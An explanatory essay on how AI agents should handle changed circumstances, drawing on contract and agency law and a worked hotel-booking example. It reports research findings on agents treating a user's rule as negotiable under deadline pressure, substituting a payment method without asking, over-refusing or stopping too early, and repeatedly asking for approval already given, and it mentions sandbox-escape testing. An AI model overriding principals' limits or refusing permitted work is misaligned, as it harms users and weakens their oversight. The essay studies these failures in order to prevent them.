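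The agent has no money at stake, but it isn't neutral. Training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, and it writes the account of the facts that the company would use to judge the change. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to plan a trip to meet a deadline under a strict rule against air travel. It first tried trains and several other alternatives. Once the system confirmed that no permitted route would meet the deadline, the agent began treating the rule as negotiable, though only the user could decide whether the rule or the deadline should give way. When the researchers separated the planning part of the agent from signals of urgency, the violations fell sharply.

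*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model diagnoses another's failures at office tasks, such as transferring equipment between employees. The diagnosing model's instructions forbid it to recommend changing a value that the task specifies, such as the person who should receive the equipment: "Those values are requirements, not knobs." If a required step would unavoidably destroy something else the task requires, the agent should refuse that step and finish every other step that is still safe, much as the caterer must serve dinner without the fireworks.

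### Stopping while a permitted route is open

Under the same instructions, an agent can also go wrong by stopping too soon. An early stop counts as a safe completion only if the agent found the real obstacle and "no legal next action remained". For example, if moving a laptop to another country needs approval, the agent should request it and then try again.

It is troubling that the agent in this example can approve such requests with one of its own tools. Gao and colleagues treat this as a legitimate path, and within their test it is, but in a real company an agent that approved its own request would be a party deciding its own case.

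GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the four models tested, often stopped at a policy concern instead of looking for a permitted solution. With the full system, it never broke a policy but completed only 65% of the tasks, while the other three models completed 75 to 85% and followed the policies in 95% of runs. There were only 20 test tasks, so the gaps in completion amount to two to four tasks. Refusals earned credit only on tasks already labelled as infeasible, and the agent's explanation didn't affect the score, so a refusal for the wrong reason could earn full marks.

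Terra showed the same habit in a much larger study. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs to make and introduced faults, such as a folder the agent could not write to. Some faults needed outside help. Others blocked only the testing, so the right response was to save the repair and report that it was unverified. One fault was temporary, with the agent's working environment failing twice and then recovering. These cases correspond fairly well, in that order, to impossibility, partial impracticability and temporary impracticability.

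When outside help was necessary, agents had usually seen enough evidence of this by the seventh or eighth step, yet they made an average of 39 further attempts. About a third used up all 80 steps, compared with only 6.7% when agents had a tool for handing the problem to a human. But agents with the tool also made ten handoffs, nine of them by Terra, in which they gave up on the temporary fault without having repaired anything, when one more attempt would have got past it. Ten is a small number in a study of 19,371 runs, and the gain elsewhere was far larger, but in these cases the agents treated a temporary obstacle as permanent.

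*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) also found that agents frequently carried on with tasks for which they lacked an essential capability. An agent that makes substitutions can also finish something other than what the user wanted. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 phone tasks for an invented user. In 13 of the tasks, the option the user would normally choose was unavailable. The agent was supposed to tell the user, then take an alternative the user would accept, or stop if there was none.

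Ning and colleagues describe agents that kept trying to get the missing item, substituted another without saying so, or left it out. The models did ask 2.3 times as many questions when an option was missing, so they seem to respond better to a visible obstacle than to an unstated detail. Thirteen tasks are too few to rank the models on this.

### When an agent may adapt without asking

The law and these tests suggest that an agent may, without asking, change how it carries out an instruction if the change serves the same purpose, uses ordinary means, respects every limit the principal set and is easy to reverse, and if the agent reports it promptly.

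A substitute serves the same purpose only if it changes only incidental details. Which details are incidental depends on the principal. One buyer may care only that the wheat arrives, while another needs a refrigerated ship. Under section 2-614, a buyer must accept a reasonable substitute, but a company can reject one from its agent for any reason. The agent therefore needs evidence that the company would accept the change, not just a good argument that it should.

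Ordinary means are those that people normally use for such a task. If the hotel's website is down, the agent can phone. It shouldn't open an account in a colleague's name to get around a booking site's block on the company's account.

The principal's limits include choices as well as budgets. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines a test in which a customer changing a flight confirmed that they would pay with a travel certificate. The agent tried the certificate, then switched to the customer's gift card without asking. It received full marks because the final records showed the right flights and the expected payment. Grading only the final records rewards agents for overriding choices like the customer's choice of how to pay.

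Sales law has no real counterpart to reversibility. A seller who ships by another shipping line pays for his own mistake if the buyer rightly refuses the goods. An agent's mistake costs its principal money, so the agent should prefer a booking with free cancellation. An email telling 40 guests to go to a different hotel is harder to undo, even with a second email.

When an agent promptly reports a reversible change, the company still has time to undo it. Section 2-615(c) similarly requires a seller who can deliver only part of an order to tell the buyer in good time. An agent that changes a booking on Monday and reports it on Friday, after the free cancellation period has ended, has taken away the company's choice to cancel for free.

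Several small changes can each meet these conditions but fail them when combined. An agent might move the booking to another hotel, then shift it by one night because that hotel is busy, then replace ten single rooms with five doubles. It should compare the result with the company's original instruction, not with its own previous version.

### A nearby hotel at €195

Suppose the named hotel burns down before the agent has booked. A hotel two streets away offers 40 rooms at €195 a night, with free cancellation for a week. Three nights would cost €23,400, which is €1,800 more than the company expected and €1,600 below its €25,000 budget.

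If the company had written "the Grand, or something similar near the conference center", the choice of hotel would be a detail, like the choice of steamer. The agent could book the rooms and immediately report the reason, the extra cost and the cancellation deadline.

If the company named only the Grand, the hotel may be more like the tract of spruce. The conference might be taking place in its ballroom, and then it would be unclear whether 40 people still need rooms on that street. The agent should ask the second hotel for a free hold, which wouldn't commit the company, and send the company the details.

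The agent must also know the final price before it books. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of risky agent behavior, includes two hotel cases. If the user asked only for a comparison and the agent books a hotel, the error is an unauthorized goal. If the user asked for a booking within a budget and the agent books before checking the full cost, the nights covered and whether the stay can be cancelled, the error is a skipped check. Here that check could change what the agent should do. If the Grand's €180 included breakfast and the second hotel charges €15 for it, breakfast for 40 guests over three mornings adds €1,800. The total becomes €25,200, which is €200 over budget, so the agent has to go back to the company.

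If the fire damaged only one wing and the Grand can still offer 28 rooms, those would cost €15,120 and another 12 at the second hotel would cost €7,020, for a total of €22,140. That is €1,260 less than moving everyone, but it splits the group between two hotels. The company should have the choice that the Code gives the buyer of damaged goods. The agent can hold 28 rooms at the Grand and all 40 at the second hotel, if both holds are free, and ask which arrangement the company prefers.

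### A cheaper hotel in another city

An agent that finds nothing else nearby might look further away. Suppose a good hotel in another city, 50 minutes away by train, has 40 rooms at €150 a night. Three nights would cost €18,000, and train tickets at €20 a day for 40 people over three days would add €2,400. The total of €20,400 is less than the company originally planned to spend.

The price, dates and number of rooms fit, and the cancellation terms may be generous. But the company wanted its guests near the conference, and they would now spend almost two hours a day on trains and miss the evening events. The low price cannot make up for this, because the company never said it would accept a worse location to save money.

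The agent shouldn't make even a cancellable booking there, because the company might see "40 rooms booked" and stop looking for something closer. The agent can include the hotel in its report as a last resort, with the travel time next to the price. If the organizers have moved the conference to that city, the hotel may be ideal. But the company has to decide whether its guests are still going, so the agent should send it the organizers' notice along with the €150 rate.

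## Asking: notice, renegotiation and renewed authorization

After the agent sends the organizers' notice, the company decides what to do. While waiting for an answer, the agent can keep working, stop, or treat silence as agreement. Businesses face the same choice when one of them reports trouble with a contract. Lawmakers have written procedures for this situation, which differ mainly on what happens during the wait.

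### A silent seller loses his excuse

A seller whose factory burns down may pass the basic-assumption test and still be in breach. Under the Maine Legislature's *§2-615. Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions*, he keeps his excuse only if he also notifies the buyer "seasonably", meaning in good time. If he can deliver part of the order, he must estimate how much. (Maine numbers these paragraphs 1 to 3, where the uniform text uses a to c.)

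The buyer then decides what to do under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-616*. Suppose he has ordered 500 tons of a chemical for June and 500 for July, and the seller writes that an explosion has cut the June delivery to 300. The buyer may write back to accept the 300 tons or to end the June part of the contract. If the June shortage substantially impairs the value of the whole contract, he may end the July part too. If he does not agree to take the 300 tons within a reasonable time of no more than 30 days, the whole June delivery lapses but the July order stands.

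The parties cannot contract out of these rules, except where the seller has accepted a greater obligation. A seller's standard form presumably could not make a buyer's silence count as agreement to the smaller delivery.

### Renegotiating while the work goes on

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, publishes principles that businesses can adopt for international contracts. Under *Chapter 6* of these principles, a party must normally perform even at a heavy loss. The exception is hardship, which occurs when events fundamentally alter the balance of the contract by raising the cost of one side's performance or lowering the value of what it receives. The events must be beyond that party's control, outside the risks it accepted, and not something it could reasonably have taken into account. A frustrated purpose can count as hardship if both sides knew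 or ought to have known the purpose.

A carrier who wants 5% more because fuel has become expensive is not in hardship. A disposal company is in hardship if it has agreed to store a customer's waste at a fixed price for four years and, after two years, the government sets storage prices ten times higher. The hardship covers only the remaining two years.

A party in hardship may ask to renegotiate, but it must do so without undue delay and give its grounds so that the other side can judge the claim. UNIDROIT treats a request without grounds as late unless the grounds are obvious. A late request does not forfeit the right, but it may lead a court to doubt that the hardship was real.

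A party who asks to renegotiate may stop performing only in extraordinary circumstances, because hardship is exceptional and UNIDROIT's drafters feared that parties would abuse the remedy. Suppose new safety rules require a contractor to add equipment to a plant he is building. He may pause for the time he needs to comply, and he may withhold the extra equipment until the customer agrees to a new price. If the talks fail, either side may go to court, which can end the contract, adapt it, send the parties back to negotiate, or leave the terms unchanged. The later edition, UNIDROIT (2016), kept the wording of this procedure.

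Article 1195 of the French Civil Code lets a party ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous and the party had not accepted that risk. In a translation commissioned by the French Ministry of Justice, the party "must continue to perform" during the talks. A caterer who has agreed to supply a school with 200 lunches a day at €4 each would lose €1,000 on each day of talks if a crisis raised his cost to €9 a lunch. If the parties cannot agree within a reasonable time, either can ask a court to revise the contract or end it.

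Parties to a French contract can agree to exclude or adjust the article, and Houlié (2018), in *Amendement N° CL4*, defended the judge's power to revise a contract partly on that ground.

### What silence means

The table compares these rules with the agency rule on changed circumstances, and with another article of the French code that concerns authority.

| Rule | While the reply is pending | If no reply comes |
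|---|---|---|
| UCC 2-616 | The buyer can still accept the late or smaller delivery | The affected deliveries lapse after 30 days at most |
| UNIDROIT 6.2.3 | The party that asked keeps performing, with rare exceptions | Either party may go to court |
| French article 1195 | The party that asked keeps performing | Either party may ask a court to revise or end the contract |
| Agency rule on changed circumstances | The legal agent's authority may stop at once | He still has no authority to go ahead |
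| French article 1158 | An outsider waits to learn whether a legal agent has authority | The law treats the legal agent as authorized |

None of these rules was written for AI, so matching them to an agent's situation is an inference.

An agent should keep working when a change makes the task harder or more expensive but the result is still clearly wanted. Suppose an agent backs up a company's customer records every night, and the storage price rises from €40 to €60 a month but stays within the agent's limit. The agent should ask whether the company wants another supplier and keep making the backups in the meantime, since missing one might lose records. The drafters' fear of abuse applies here too, since an agent could use questions to avoid tedious work.

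The same rule would be harmful for a purchase whose reason may have disappeared. The French caterer loses his own money while he waits, whereas an AI agent that carries on spends its principal's money. The agency rule is better here because the agent stops before committing the company. But that rule sets no deadline, so a question could stay open for months. Section 2-616 sets one, and when it passes, the contract lapses only for the affected deliveries. An agent that combined the two rules would hold back the doubtful purchase at once, continue with everything else, and drop the purchase at a stated time if nobody answered.

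Article 1158 is the only rule in the table that treats silence as approval. A hotel that doubts whether a representative may book 40 rooms can write to the company and ask. If the letter warns that silence will count as confirmation, and the company does not answer in time, the representative counts as authorized. The rule protects an outsider who can't see what the company told its representative. An agent that writes "unless I hear from you by 18:00, I will book" claims the same protection for itself. If its manager is on a long flight and hasn't opened the message, she has decided nothing, so she has not renewed the agent's authorization. The company can still agree in advance that silence means approval, for example by telling the agent to book if it cannot reach anyone.

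Under article 1155, a representative whose authority is defined only generally may carry out acts of conservation or management. This rule is a fair guide to what an agent may do while it waits. Extending a free hold or saving a copy of an offer keeps the company's choice open, but paying a deposit does not.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying "faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), faithfulness to intent does not mean literal obedience. A model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority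 she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. An agent that infers why a company wants 40 rooms could do the same.

The guidance on when to pause comes mainly from OpenAI's rules on side effects. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says a model should minimize irreversible actions, keep its actions proportionate to the objective, avoid bad surprises and favor reversible steps, while weighing these against finishing the task quickly and well. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

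Infobae reports that the October 2026 revision has clearer guidance on authorization and an explicit guide to supporting human oversight and correction. It also makes the control of side effects a user-level principle. OpenAI had explained in March that only explicit instructions override defaults at this level. A company could therefore presumably tell its agent explicitly to book without checking back, but the agent should not infer permission from a manager's impatience.

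OpenAI also clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" in an August 18 update, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). For example, a user might ask a chatbot why a living actor died. An instruction whose premise was true on Monday but false by Wednesday is harder to handle, because its wording contains no error and the model has to check whether the facts have changed. The considerations in the March list would make an agent careful about a nonrefundable booking, but they include no test of whether the reason for the booking still exists and no default for when nobody answers the agent's question.

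Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A better example would be a case where a hold is about to expire and the manager has not replied. CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

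CNA compares the revision to Anthropic's approach of guiding Claude with a written "constitution" of principles. In August, Anthropic gave more specific instructions, though only for hacking tests. It told testers to first have the model try to escape from its sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It also told them to confirm beforehand that a challenge is solvable, because agents that cannot reach their target often look for other ways to finish. Anthropic also built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

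Ending the task makes sense when a model is about to attack a stranger's computer, but a booking agent with an unanswered question needs to pause without abandoning the rest of the work.

### A pause that names what is missing

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes such a pause and calls it informed abstention. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents have a "compliance bias", an incentive to proceed even when they lack the information or permission to do so. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones, and most benchmarks count only finished tasks. The paper cites a study in which web-agent graders gave a score of zero both to an agent that held back and to one that leaked a user's credit card.

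In their design, the agent pauses because of a specific gap, and the type of gap determines what it does next. If the instruction lacks a required detail, the agent asks for it. For example, if it is told to give Sarah a bonus and the company has two Sarahs, it asks which one, how much and why. If it cannot confirm a fact that the next step depends on, it makes one limited check, then continues or hands the matter to a person. If the step would create a commitment that nobody has clearly approved, it prepares everything, states exactly what it is about to do, and asks for approval. Each pause leaves a record of the blocked step, the unmet condition and the outcome.

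Software outside the model enforces this by intercepting every action the agent tries to take and checking that the required details are present. It also polls the system the agent is acting on, up to five times, to confirm that system's state. A separate AI model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user has approved the action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian prefer this to written instructions because hostile text can make a model ignore its instructions but cannot disable a check that runs outside it.

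The study tested seven models on 144 simulated personnel and server tasks. In 120 of the tasks something was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied it. The table gives results for four of the models. The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous tasks in which the agent held back, and the second is the share of approved tasks it carried out.

| Model | Told not to delay | Told to check sensitive steps | Checks enforced by software |
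|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Mild advice to check sensitive steps led GPT-4o to carry out only one in 24 approved tasks, as it kept asking for confirmation it already had. Claude Opus 4.6 was reluctant to act even when told not to delay. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 also tended to hold back.

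The prompt for the last column's condition also told the agent not to ask again if the user had already approved. That instruction alone might explain much of GPT-4o's recovery from 4% to 92%, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian did not test it without the software. The first column is a poor measure of how often agents pause by default, because the agent was told not to delay. There were only 24 approved tasks, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call their results preliminary.

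The study also does not show whether people read what they approve. Its users were scripted, so no busy manager had to read and decide on 50 requests. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want approval requests to name the specific action and its key details, so that people are not "clicking through a vague warning". This precaution is sensible, but the study did not test it.

When a premise fails, the most serious gap in the design is that an earlier approval may be out of date. The separate model checks whether the user has approved the action at any point in the conversation. If a manager approved a booking at the Grand on Monday and the Grand burned down on Wednesday, the approval is still in the conversation. The system-state check could catch this, but only if someone had configured the software to verify that the hotel was open. One remedy, inferred from agency law, would be to store the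 facts each approval relied on, such as the hotel, the price and the event, and cancel the approval when one of them changes.

### What a request should contain

The legal procedures and *Designing for Doubt* suggest most of the contents of a good request:

- What happened and when, with evidence attached. UNIDROIT requires grounds for the same reason.
- What is still available and its full price, as a seller must estimate what he can still deliver.
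- The exact step the agent proposes, so that a yes approves something specific.
- The other choices, including doing nothing.
- What the agent has already done or paid, and whether it caused the problem.
- The deadline, the reason for it, and what the agent will do if nobody answers. Article 1158 demands a similar warning in the outsider's letter.

The request should fit on a phone screen, because the main drawback of asking is that it takes up a manager's time. The agent can put its reasoning in an attachment.

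### The hold expires at 18:00

Suppose the Grand burned down on Monday, and the conference is six weeks away. The company had named only the Grand. On Thursday morning a hotel two streets away, the Park, agrees to hold 40 rooms at €195 until 18:00. This time the group rate is nonrefundable. The agent writes to the manager at 10:15 and has no answer by 16:30. It asks the Park for another day, and the Park refuses. It then sends this:

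> **Decision needed by 18:00 today: 40 conference rooms**
>
> The Grand burned down on Monday (notice attached). The Park, two streets away, is holding 40 rooms for the same three nights at €195 per room per night, breakfast included. The total is €23,400, which is €1,800 more than planned and €1,600 under your budget. We can't cancel once we book, and I have not booked or paid for anything. If you reply "book" by 18:00, I will book the rooms at this price. If you reply "release", I will release them. If you don't answer, I will let the hold lapse at 18:00. The price then rises to €210, or €25,200 in total, which is €200 over your budget, and the Park may sell some of the rooms. I also wrote at 10:15 and left a message with your office at 15:00.

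Letting the rooms go is reasonable because the agent's authority covered only the Grand, and the fire may have ended the conference too. Booking them wastes €23,400 if the company turns out not to want them. If it does want them, waiting costs €1,800, provided the Park still has them. Waiting therefore has the lower expected cost when the chance that the company no longer wants the rooms is above about 7%.

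Different facts would change the answer. If the guests were arriving that evening and nobody could be reached, the emergency rule that lets a shipmaster sell spoiling cargo would give some support to booking. If the Park allowed free cancellation for a week, and the company had asked for the Grand "or something similar", the agent could book before 18:00 and tell the manager that it would cancel on the last free day unless she confirmed. She would then have a week to reply.

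Until 18:00 the agent can draft the message to the guests without sending it, and contact the manager's deputy if the company has named one. It should not keep asking colleagues until one says yes, because someone in marketing, for example, has no more authority over the booking than the agent has.

At 18:00 the agent lets the hold lapse and tells the manager that 40 guests have no rooms. At 19:00 she writes back "book". She was answering a question about rooms at €195, but the Park now charges €210. If the Park will honor the old price for all 40 rooms, the agent can book them. Otherwise the agent has to ask her again, with the new total of €25,200 in the first line of the message.
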